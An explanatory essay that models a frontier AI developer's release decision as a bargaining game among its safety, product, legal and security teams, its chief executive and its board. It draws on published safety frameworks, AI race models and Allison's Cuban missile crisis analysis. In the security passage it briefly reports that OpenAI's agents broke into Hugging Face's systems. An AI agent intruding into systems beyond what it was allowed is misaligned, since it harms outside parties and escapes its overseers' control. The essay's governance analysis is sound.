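# A frontier AI developer's release decision as a game among its internal units

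## What is decided at a release, and who inside the company takes part?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can currently do. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that determines how the model responds to any input. When training ends, nobody outside the company can use the model yet. The release decision is the company's choice of whether to make the model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards.

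A frontier AI developer contains safety staff, product teams, lawyers, a security team, a policy team, a chief executive and a board. They have different jobs and different information, and they don't all want the same release. Outsiders tend to describe a release decision as if one person had made it, saying that OpenAI held a model back or that Meta published a model's weights, and often this shorthand does no harm. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can represent the company either as one decision-maker or as several. Political scientists who study governments call the second approach bureaucratic politics, in which an organisation's decisions result from bargaining among officials with different positions and aims. To compare the two approaches, one first needs to know what is decided at a release and who takes part.

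### The forms of release

Companies widen access to a model in stages. The first is internal use, when employees use the model for their own tasks. Next come selected partners, perhaps a few customers, outside testers or government bodies. A limited interface then lets more people send the model requests through a chat window or an API (a connection between their software and the company's), subject to caps and filters, while the weights stay on the company's servers. General availability opens the interface to anyone who signs up. With open weights, the company publishes the weights themselves, and anyone can download, run and modify them.

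The order isn't strict, because the kind of access and the people who get it can vary separately. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, lay out the options as a grid of four styles of access and four groups who might receive them. The styles are a chat interface, an API for getting answers, an API for fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples) and download of the weights. The groups are governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. A developer can decide on each of the sixteen combinations separately. It might give a government institute the weights, trusted researchers the fine-tuning API and everybody else a chat window. Kembery and Reed call the resulting pattern an access regime, and they judged companies' procedures for choosing one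 at the time to be ad hoc and opaque.

OpenAI has since written some of this grading into its procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a company post from November, divides a model's life into three stages: research in sandboxes (computing environments sealed off from the outside), internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Release decisions can also continue after launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under those rules, enabling fine-tuning for an existing model or publishing its weights can count as a new deployment that needs a new review.

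For each step toward wider release, the company chooses a date and a set of safeguards, which can be stricter or looser. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor usage and block offenders, or restrict the strongest capabilities to customers whose identity it has checked. It could launch in March with strict filters, for example, or in June with looser ones.

A company can narrow or close an interface the day after release, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Kembery and Reed therefore urge special caution about downloadable weights. They also warn that too little access can delay outside safety research, prevent valuable uses from being developed and concentrate decisions about the technology among fewer people.

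The decision is easier to model if all this is reduced to one number, the weeks of further testing before release. But a model that includes only the release date can't represent deals about access. Two units that disagree about the date may still agree, for example, to give partners access in March and the public access in May.

### What each unit does, and what it answers for

A unit is a group or office inside the company with its own task. Company documents describe the formal duties of the safety reviewers, the chief executive and the board. Most of what follows about the product, legal, security and policy teams is inferred from the nature of their jobs, as is nearly everything about who gets the praise or the blame. Particular companies may well differ.

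Safety staff test the model. At OpenAI, every model covered by the Preparedness Framework goes through automated evaluations before deployment, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If a model needs special protections, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could come about, how well the planned protections work and what risk remains. So safety staff are usually the first to learn that a model can do something alarming. Their incentives look lopsided, because people will ask who cleared a model that helped someone build a weapon, but nobody will see a disaster that caution prevented. This should push them towards more testing. But OpenAI also asks its safety reviewers to keep their recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so they have to take delay into account too.

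A product team turns the model into something people can use and pay for. It builds the interface, lines up launch customers and plans the launch date. It presumably gets credit for users and revenue, and blame if the launch comes a month after a rival's. It is also the first to hear what customers want and what competitors seem about to ship. These influences matter even if nobody is reckless. Kembery and Reed point out that an access regime can attract more paying customers while also making malicious users more capable, and the product team is likely to see the customers well before anyone sees the malicious users.

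Lawyers compare the planned release with the company's legal duties, which have grown. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. An opposing lawyer would ask for that document after an accident. Litigation is a real prospect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has made that finding. Because a legal team gets more blame for a lost lawsuit than credit for a smooth launch, one would expect it to prefer delay where the duties are unclear. It may also care a lot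 about the written record without having its own view of the danger.

The security team protects the weights and the company's networks. Its role in the process is partly documented, since the Preparedness Framework requires strong security controls while a sufficiently dangerous model is still in development. Unfinished security work can therefore delay a model before anyone has set a launch date. Security staff are also the first to learn about intrusions. Since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the team has also had to look for intrusions that start inside the company.

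Policy staff deal with governments and keep track of what the company has promised them. OpenAI, for instance, agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. If the company broke such a promise, the policy team would have to explain it to the officials. The team is also the unit most likely to hear early that a ministry is alarmed about a coming model. Whether policy staff want a slower release depends on whether the officials they deal with worry about accidents or about falling behind.

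The chief executive is responsible for all of this, including the revenue and the accidents, but learns about most of it from reports that other people wrote. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry about this dependence in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They argue that a safety document used to be decent evidence that somebody understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-generated paperwork have weakened the connection. Their main trial concerns a fictional robotics company, so their work identifies a danger but can't tell us how often a real developer's chief executive signs something without understanding it.

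The board is even further from the test results. It sees what management reports and what it thinks to ask for. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that OpenAI's directors will consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If directors honour the commitment, their aims at a release should differ from those of a board that answers mainly to investors and weighs safety against profit.

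The boundaries between units can change. In 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. According to the Turkish press report *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* (Yeniçağ), the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, presented the merger as a way to give safety engineers an earlier say in model development, product design and launches. It can also be read less favourably, since safety staff now report to someone who is responsible for research progress too. We can't tell from an organisation chart which reading is right, but an analyst who treats "research" and "safety" as separate parties to OpenAI's decisions has to explain how they can disagree when they share a boss.

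Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will also get deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems, according to ITPro. Some of them may learn of a problem as early as the company's own safety staff. The arrangements ITPro describes include access and published findings, but no vote on releases.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can step in

The written rules come mainly from safety frameworks, documents in which a developer defines dangerous capability levels and the protections it will require at each. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also drawn on them.

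The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets out the division of labour in the most detail. Its central body is the Safety Advisory Group, a set of company leaders from different functions. The group receives the Capabilities Report and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper tests. After receiving the Safeguards Report, it can recommend deployment, request further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. It makes the final decision on a few preliminary matters, such as whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

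The group only advises on the release itself. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go or no-go decision, may reject the group's advice, and accepts any remaining risk. Under the framework, leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a release. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

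The board, with its Safety and Security Committee, sits above the chief executive. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) gave the committee authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the framework published two months later, the committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Neither passage requires the committee to approve a launch beforehand. Directors can use these powers well only if they hear about a problem in time. Reversing a release decision would achieve very little if the model's weights were already public.

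Any employee can report a suspected violation through the company's policy for raising concerns, and can ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. But the framework's rules on decision-making contain no procedure for the group to appeal to the board if leadership rejects its recommendation.

The framework also contains what look like flat prohibitions. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model with "High" capability, one that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At "Critical" capability, which opens a new route to such harm, the company must halt development itself until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework similarly bars deployment when the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or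 a designee makes the final judgement on whether safeguards are sufficient, so much of the prohibitions' force depends on the person they are meant to restrain.

Under these rules, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The product team may be the first to hear of the rival's release, so its information can change what the safety reviewers require.

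This procedure may change. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (a kind of training by trial and reward), and mentioned that a framework to codify the practice was in progress. The November post on managing risk still names the same two bodies, though the committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI writes there only that the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations, but a blog post is weak evidence about procedure, so this wording does not establish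 that review has become optional.

A unit's actual power may also exceed what the rules grant it. In August, Glaese, whose post combines research and safety, said that training runs had to meet new safety standards before staff could continue them. The stoppage would last "as long as it takes", according to a quotation in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This requirement is much stronger than advice, although it applied to training and not to a release.

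According to GovAI, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Under version 2, in force from October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safely below the thresholds. That version also let staff anonymously notify the officer of possible breaches.

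Version 3, a comprehensive rewrite, replaced that policy in February 2026 and introduced published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. On its policy page, last updated in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) summarises each revision up to version 3.3. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause development even where the policy doesn't require it. Under version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints members of Anthropic's board, can request external review of a Risk Report, approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These new powers over information could embarrass managers who wanted to release a dangerous model, but they don't allow the trust to block the release.

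Anthropic's summaries don't identify who recommends and who decides on a release under version 3. The summaries are a log of changes, so the policy itself may still specify these roles. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review process that precedes internal deployment, the first step toward release.

| Developer and rules | Do safety staff advise or block? | Who else can step in? | What happens if nobody decides? |
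|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Advise. Leadership can decide without them. | The board can reverse a decision; its committee can delay a release. | If the advisory group is silent, leadership can proceed. If leadership is silent: not stated. |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 | Not stated in the published summaries of changes. | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external review of Risk Reports. | Not stated in the published summaries of changes. |

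The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have their own frameworks, and their arrangements shouldn't be inferred from those in the table. Descriptions of these arrangements can also go out of date quickly, as Meta's case shows. In 2024, Kembery and Reed quoted Meta's chief executive as willing to withhold a model's weights if its capabilities changed qualitatively and openness no longer seemed responsible, and they noted that Meta hadn't explained how it would decide. By April 2025, Meta had published a Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI credited with informing some of its own criteria.

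### The vocabulary of games

We need a few terms to turn an account like this into a prediction, and a shared flat can illustrate them. Ana, Ben and Chloe have to set the thermostat. Ana prefers 18 degrees, Ben 20 and Chloe 23, and each is less happy the further the setting is from their preference. The landlord left it at 17. The house rules require everyone's consent for any change, and today it's Chloe's turn to suggest one.

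The three flatmates are the players, which means the model treats each of them as making their own choices to pursue their own aims. A player's ideal point is the temperature they like best. The default is what happens if they reach no decision, here 17 degrees. A veto player is someone whose consent the group needs to depart from the default, and the house rule makes all three flatmates veto players.

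Chloe would like to ask for 23, but Ana would refuse anything above 19, because 19 is one degree too warm for her and the default of 17 is one degree too cold. If Ana says yes when she has nothing to lose, Chloe suggests 19 and everyone agrees. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If Chloe asked for more, Ana would refuse and the temperature would stay at 17. If Ana or Ben refused 19, they would also get 17, which is no better for Ana and worse for Ben.

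At a release, the players might be the safety staff, the product team and the chief executive, and the ideal point of each might be a different number of weeks of further testing. The company's written rules help to show who has a veto. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group is at most a player without a veto, since leadership can go ahead without it, but a release does need a decision from the chief executive or a designee. The default outcome is harder to determine, because an unapproved model would presumably stay unreleased, but once the company has announced a launch date, doing nothing may mean shipping on that date.

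Now suppose a visitor reads 19 on the thermostat and concludes that this household likes 19 degrees. The visitor has treated the flat as a unitary actor, an organisation modelled as one decision-maker with one consistent set of preferences. The visitor will predict the temperature correctly as long as nothing changes, even though 19 is nobody's favourite. Then Ana moves out. Ben, who likes 20, will accept anything up to 23 rather than stay at 17, so Chloe can now have her 23 degrees. The flat is four degrees warmer, although Ben's and Chloe's preferences haven't changed.

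## What do models that treat the developer as one actor predict?

In most published game theory about AI developers, each company has one set of preferences and makes one choice. Depending on the model, that choice may be how careful to be, when to release, or who gets access first. The easiest case to start with is a company with no rivals, which weighs delay against harm.

### One decision-maker and one date

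Suppose a decision-maker has to choose x, the number of weeks of further testing. Each week of delay costs k, perhaps in lost revenue. Releasing the model immediately would bring an expected harm of H, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Testing uncovers problems and staff fix them, so after x weeks the expected harm has fallen to H·exp(−rx), where r is the speed at which testing helps. With r = 0.2, each week removes about 18% of whatever harm remains. The decision-maker wants to make this total as small as possible:

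k·x + H·exp(−rx)

An extra week always costs k. The harm it removes is roughly r·H·exp(−rx), which is large at first and shrinks as the worst problems disappear. Testing is worthwhile until the two are equal, and solving for x gives the best choice:

x* = (1/r)·ln(rH/k)

The best choice depends only on the ratio H/k, which we can call the harm weight. A harm weight of 11.1 means an untested release looks as bad as 11.1 weeks of delay. If the harm weight is below 5, testing isn't worth the delay, and the best choice is to release immediately.

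| Player | Harm weight (H/k) | Ideal point (weeks of further testing) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 7.5 | 2 |
| Chief executive | 11.1 | 4 |
| Legal | 16.6 | 6 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 10 |

These numbers are invented for illustration. Their order follows the incentives that the units' jobs seem to create, but a real legal team could easily be more impatient than its chief executive. Because of the logarithm, doubling the harm weight adds about 3.5 weeks whatever the starting point, so two people who disagree only about whether the chance of an accident is 1% or 2% will want dates about 3.5 weeks apart.

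From here on, the example uses plain distance from the ideal point, so a chief executive who likes four weeks best dislikes two and six equally. Under the formula, too little testing is slightly worse than too much. Testing for two weeks too few is as bad for the chief executive as 0.45 weeks of delay, and testing for two weeks too many is as bad as 0.36 weeks. Leaving out this difference makes the bargaining much easier to follow.

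### Adding rivals

A company also has to consider what its competitors will do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

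A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. However, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk ε of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance at

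s = μ/(e·n)

or at complete safety if this number exceeds 1. With two teams and with e and μ both equal to 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the danger disappears. Knowledge can make things worse, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. In the two-team example with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, and it is also 67% if everybody's capabilities become public.

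Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. In their model, a merger simply lowers that number by one. The merged group has one safety level and one payoff, no matter how much the two groups disagreed before merging.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) adds release dates to this race. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and is labeled "preliminary and incomplete". In its model, two companies improve their models over time, with diminishing returns, and each chooses when to release. The company that releases first gets more than half of the market. Each company's profit is the value of its model on the release date, multiplied by its market share and discounted for the time until release.

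In Qi's numerical example, the first company to release gets 70% of the market, and profits lose about 10% of their value with each period of waiting. A company without a rival would release at time 2.40. A planner who also counted the harm to society would wait until 2.64. A company with a rival risks losing the 70% if it waits that long, so it releases at 0.38, when 70% of the market with a poor model becomes worth as much as 30% with a good one later. By the example's quality formula, the model has then reached 32% of its maximum quality, compared with 93% at the planner's date. Rivalry moves the release about two periods earlier, while ignoring the harm to society moves it only about a quarter of a period earlier.

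Qi has both companies release at time 0.38, but the example's numbers don't support this. If both released then, each would get half the market for a poor model, worth about 0.15 in the example's units. A company that let its rival go first and released at 2.40 would get about 0.21. Either company would gain by waiting, so simultaneous release isn't an equilibrium. One early release and one late one is a more plausible outcome. The first release would still be premature, but the model doesn't give good grounds for Qi's first testable prediction, that rival launches will cluster in time.

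Other single-actor models differ on the effect of adding competitors. Qi finds that more competitors bring releases forward, and Armstrong and colleagues find that they usually add danger. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that recklessness arises only with at least two competitors but declines as more join. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also delay deployment, because a company may prefer to wait and learn from its rivals' experiments. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry's resources among more companies shifts effort towards speed. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off.

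An analyst who treats the company as one actor still has to choose among these models, because their predictions differ, in some cases even on whether another competitor makes a release more or less reckless.

### Deciding who gets access first

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, ask how long software defenders should have early access to an AI model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice first and the others respond. The lab moves first, and then a defender and an attacker race over each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a patch that has already shipped.

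The lab can release the model to both sides at once, give the defender a head start or withhold the model from both. Its payoff is

U = u_Def − c_delay·ℓ

where u_Def is the defender's welfare, which falls with the damage from attacks and the cost of the defender's work. The second term is the cost of waiting. It multiplies c_delay, the cost of each round of delay, by ℓ, the number of rounds during which the attacker lacks the new model. A round is about a week, and the whole game lasts 48 rounds.

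Solving the game requires the probability that each step will succeed in a given week with the help of a given AI model. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona read the same benchmark results and the developers' published reports on their models, then estimated five probabilities for each of five AI models, from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On average, the panel gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 14% chance per week of helping to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and Mythos Preview a 26% chance.

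When the attacker and the defender always get the newest model at the same time, the defender's welfare hardly changes between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. A head start helps the defender more, because it can ship patches before the attacker catches up. To test how much this depends on the panel's estimates, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of probabilities for each step from one AI model to the next, based on how much the personas' estimates varied. Giving defenders access first was the lab's best choice in 80 to 95% of the draws. The share was highest for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where the calculated head start was 24 weeks when the two sides raced over two flaws at once.

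Anthropic did give selected partners early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Mozilla reportedly fixed 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release. But the programme was already under way when Landolt and colleagues wrote, so the match isn't a successful forecast. The range of 80 to 95% also reflects only the disagreement among five personas of one language model, and all five may share the same mistakes.

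The cost of delay is a bigger problem for predicting a real release. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and settled on one at which a limited head start beats both extremes in a test case. For Mythos Preview, some head start was the best choice at every cost they examined, but its length depended on the cost they chose.

### The case for a single actor

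One defense of all these models is that they need few assumptions. The base example derives a release date from one harm weight and one testing speed. With four players, the analyst would need four ideal points and would also have to specify who makes proposals, who can refuse them, what happens if nobody agrees and what each player knows. Outsiders rarely observe any of this. They see launch dates, prices and competitors' launches. With so many unobserved details to adjust, an analyst could fit a model of the internal game to almost any release after the fact, whereas observed releases can contradict a single-actor model.

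Control also looks concentrated on paper, at least under OpenAI's rules, which leave the release to the chief executive. If the chief executive in the example really decides alone, the company tests for four weeks. The ideal points of product, legal and safety could all change without moving the date, so there would be no reason to include them. (Whether chief executives can ignore their staff this easily is a question about power inside companies that these models don't ask.)

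Competition is another reason to treat a company as one actor. A company whose internal quarrels keep making it late should lose customers and investors, and the companies that remain should behave as if they had one aim. In the example, competition raises k, the cost of a week's delay. If a competitor's approaching launch multiplied k by five for every unit, product, legal and the chief executive would all want to release immediately, and safety would want only two weeks of testing. Three of the four units would agree, so it would hardly matter which of them was in charge. Polborn's result implies something similar across companies. In equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless one determines which levels are possible. The outcome of an argument inside a more cautious company would then change very little.

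There is some evidence for this pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a race in which safe development moves a player forward one step per round and unsafe development one and a half. Falling behind led players to take more risks. But each company in the game is a single player, so the experiment can show how pressure affects one decision-maker, not whether it overcomes disagreement among several. Qi cites a real case, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause when safety measures lagged behind. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that acting alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. This fits the race model well, but Anthropic could have made the same revision because of a change in who was winning its internal arguments.

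The argument from competition is also weaker when competitive pressure is moderate. If the loss from each week of delay only doubles, the chief executive's preferred delay falls from 4 weeks to about half a week and the safety unit's falls from 10 weeks to 6.5, so their preferred dates are still six weeks apart. A frontier developer with a lot of money and few competitors may be able to keep operating for years despite internal quarrels.

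### What the weight on harm conceals

The three main models differ widely in how much they assume a developer cares about harm, and none bases its assumption on observing a company. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team suffers fully from a disaster because its payoff drops to zero. In Qi's model, companies give no weight to harm outside the company, and only the planner counts it. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the lab counts every loss to defenders as its own.

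One could try to infer the harm weight from a company's behaviour. If a company releases after four weeks of testing, solving the base formula for the harm weight gives 11.1. That might be the chief executive's own view. But a company with no decisive chief executive would also release after four weeks if it settled on a compromise that gave 88% of the influence to product's harm weight (7.5) and 12% to safety's (36.9), because the weighted average is also about 11.

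If the safety staff lose their influence, the first company still releases after four weeks, because its chief executive never depended on them. The second follows the product team and releases after two weeks. An analyst who had estimated a harm weight of 11.1 from past releases would predict no change at either company and be wrong about the second. Some groups provably behave like a single decision-maker, but an analyst can't assume that a company is one of them just because one harm weight fits its past releases.

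The weight also mixes beliefs with values, because H contains both the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose new tests show that an accident is twice as likely as everybody thought. If the whole company learns this, every ideal point rises by 3.5 weeks and the chief executive wants to wait until week 7.5. If only the safety staff know, the chief executive still wants to wait until week 4. A single-actor model allows only one belief for the company, so the analyst has to decide whose belief to use. The analyst faces the same choice with the cost of delay, since a missed launch date may matter a great deal to the product team and hardly at all to the lawyers.

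Qi's preprint reports in passing, citing industry sources, that competitive urgency led companies to overrule employees who had asked to delay releases. This account is second-hand, and Qi treats it as evidence of the race. It could support a single-actor model, because the employees' objections apparently didn't change the outcome. But it also suggests that people inside these companies wanted different release dates and that somebody had the power to overrule the rest. Qi's profit formula includes neither the disagreement nor that power.

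### Models with more players

Two short searches of recent preprints found no published model that treats a developer's safety, product and legal teams as separate players in a release decision. This is weak evidence that none exists, since such a model could have appeared in a management or political science journal, or used different terms.

Researchers have added players outside the company. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) includes developers, regulators, users and media commentators. Each developer makes one choice, between a safe product and an unsafe one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) divides the work between a company that builds a general-purpose model and specialists who adapt it for fields such as medicine or law. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak safety requirement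 for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe, because the first company invests less and leaves the specialists to meet the requirement. A product team might rely on the safety staff in the same way, but Laufer and colleagues don't model units within the company.

Two other works come closer to modelling what happens inside a company. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test situations for AI models, the head of trust and safety at a fictional developer must choose between enforcing strict safeguards and quietly loosening them. This person bargains with a competitor's safety lead and has no colleagues who could object. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) borrows from organisational economics, the study of how incentives work within firms. The conflict it models inside the firm is between the owner and an AI system to which the owner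 has delegated work.

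## Why would a chief executive have to bargain with their own staff?

A model with several players will predict the four weeks the chief executive prefers unless it includes a reason for the chief executive to give way to their own staff. Political scientists have argued about this problem for more than fifty years, mostly in the case of American presidents, and the usual starting point is a study of the Cuban missile crisis.

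### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and a group of advisers called the ExCom considered six responses, from doing nothing to invading the island, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Allison explained this choice in three ways in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), which he expanded into the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). He compared the analyst to someone who watches a chess game on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. The moves could come from one player trying to win, which is the natural guess, from a loose alliance of organisations that each move their own pieces by routine, or from several players who share the pieces and bargain over every move.

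The first explanation treats the government as a single rational actor, and the analyst shows that its action was a sensible way to reach its goals. The blockade was firmer than doing nothing and less dangerous than an air strike, and it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In the single-actor models of an AI release, the company likewise tested for four weeks because the loss from a fifth week would have outweighed the harm it prevented.

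The second explanation is organisational routine. Leaders choose among the things their organisations already know how to do. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972), a critical reply to Allison, retells a good example. The ExCom wanted to know about a small air strike on some 40 missile sites, but the Air Force talked about 500 sorties because its existing plan was to bomb in support of an invasion. It had also classified the missiles as mobile, so its commander wouldn't guarantee that a small strike would destroy them all. Civilian experts found out a week later that the missiles weren't mobile, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade. Similarly, a developer might test for four weeks because its standard set of evaluations takes four weeks to run. Those evaluations might also test mainly for the dangers that worried people about the previous model.

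The third explanation is bureaucratic politics, in which the president is the strongest of several officials who bargain over a decision. Applied to a release delayed by four weeks, the explanation is that the product team pushed for two weeks, the safety staff pushed for ten, and they settled on four after some trading, perhaps a shorter delay in return for stricter filters.

All three accounts fit a release after four weeks, so an analyst needs a case in which their predictions differ. Suppose new tools make testing twice as fast, raising r in the base formula from 0.2 to 0.4. A single decision-maker with the chief executive's harm weight would then test for 3.7 weeks, hardly less than before, because each week now accomplishes more. A company that works through a fixed list of tests would release after two weeks. The bargaining account gives no date until somebody specifies the rules of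 the bargain, but it does imply that product and safety would disagree less. Product's ideal point rises from 2 weeks to 2.7 and safety's falls from 10 to 6.7, which halves the distance between them.

### The firm as a coalition

Allison took much of his second model from research on companies, above all Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). The book describes a firm as a coalition of participants who bargain over what it should do. They never fully settle their differences, but they agree on constraints that each of them can accept, often phrased as disasters to avoid. Allison used Cyert and March's term for this, the quasi-resolution of conflict.

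A coalition can tolerate conflicting goals partly because it attends to them one at a time. The units closest to a problem handle it by their own standards, and the next problem goes to other units with other standards. A developer that works like this might release one model after two weeks because everyone is focused on a rival's launch, and the next after ten weeks because an accident has just happened. An analyst who inferred the company's harm weight from the six-week average would get the legal team's weight, although the lawyers had no influence on either release.

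### What a superior can do instead

Twenty years later, Bendor and Hammond (1992) gave the most thorough criticism of all this in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. They admired Allison's project of comparing explicit models but found that none of the three was well built. They thought his rational actor was too simple to succeed. It seems to have one goal, and it decides once, faces no uncertainty, and doesn't consider how its opponent will respond. Outperforming such a model proves little about single-actor models in general. An analyst of AI releases should therefore test any account of internal bargaining against a model of the developer as a single actor that has rivals and plans ahead.

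They also rejected the claim that organisations with simple routines behave simply. One of their examples is Tit for Tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies whatever the other player did last. The rule is simple, but the behaviour it produces depends on the opponent. OpenAI's rule that it may relax its requirements after a rival's comparable release is somewhat similar. Someone who knows the rule might still be unable to predict the next release without knowing what the rival will do.

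Bendor and Hammond's central objection to the bargaining model is that it's unclear why the president would bargain with senior officials whom he appoints, can dismiss at any time and has the authority to give orders to. He also has good reasons not to. They cite March and Herbert Simon's earlier work on organisations, which argues that a superior who bargains and wins makes everyone more aware of who has power, and one who loses is weaker afterwards. Either way, by bargaining he concedes that subordinates may legitimately have goals of their own.

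The missile crisis looks more like command than bargaining. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, argued for an air strike and came away certain that the decision was Kennedy's. In the bargaining model, policies are often results that nobody intended, but the blockade seems to have been what Kennedy and his closest advisers wanted. Bendor and Hammond find no evidence in Allison's book that Kennedy preferred something else. By the same reasoning, a release after four weeks would be poor evidence of bargaining in the example company, because the chief executive wants four weeks. A release after seven weeks would be better evidence, if one knew that the chief executive still wanted four.

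Krasner goes further and thinks the president largely determines who the other players are. The president picks the heads of the big departments, who tend to share his values and feel some loyalty to him, and he dismisses them if they disagree with him for long enough. He also decides who gets to speak to him. Robert Kennedy's post as attorney general gave him no claim to a part in the crisis, but he became one of the most important participants because he was the president's brother. Departments also depend on the president's favour for their budgets and morale.

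The table of ideal points has a serious problem. It lists safety at ten weeks as though the unit's preference were fixed, but a chief executive who chooses the head of safety can choose someone who wants five. OpenAI's leadership likewise chooses the members of its Safety Advisory Group, and those appointments may settle much of any later disagreement about a model before that model exists.

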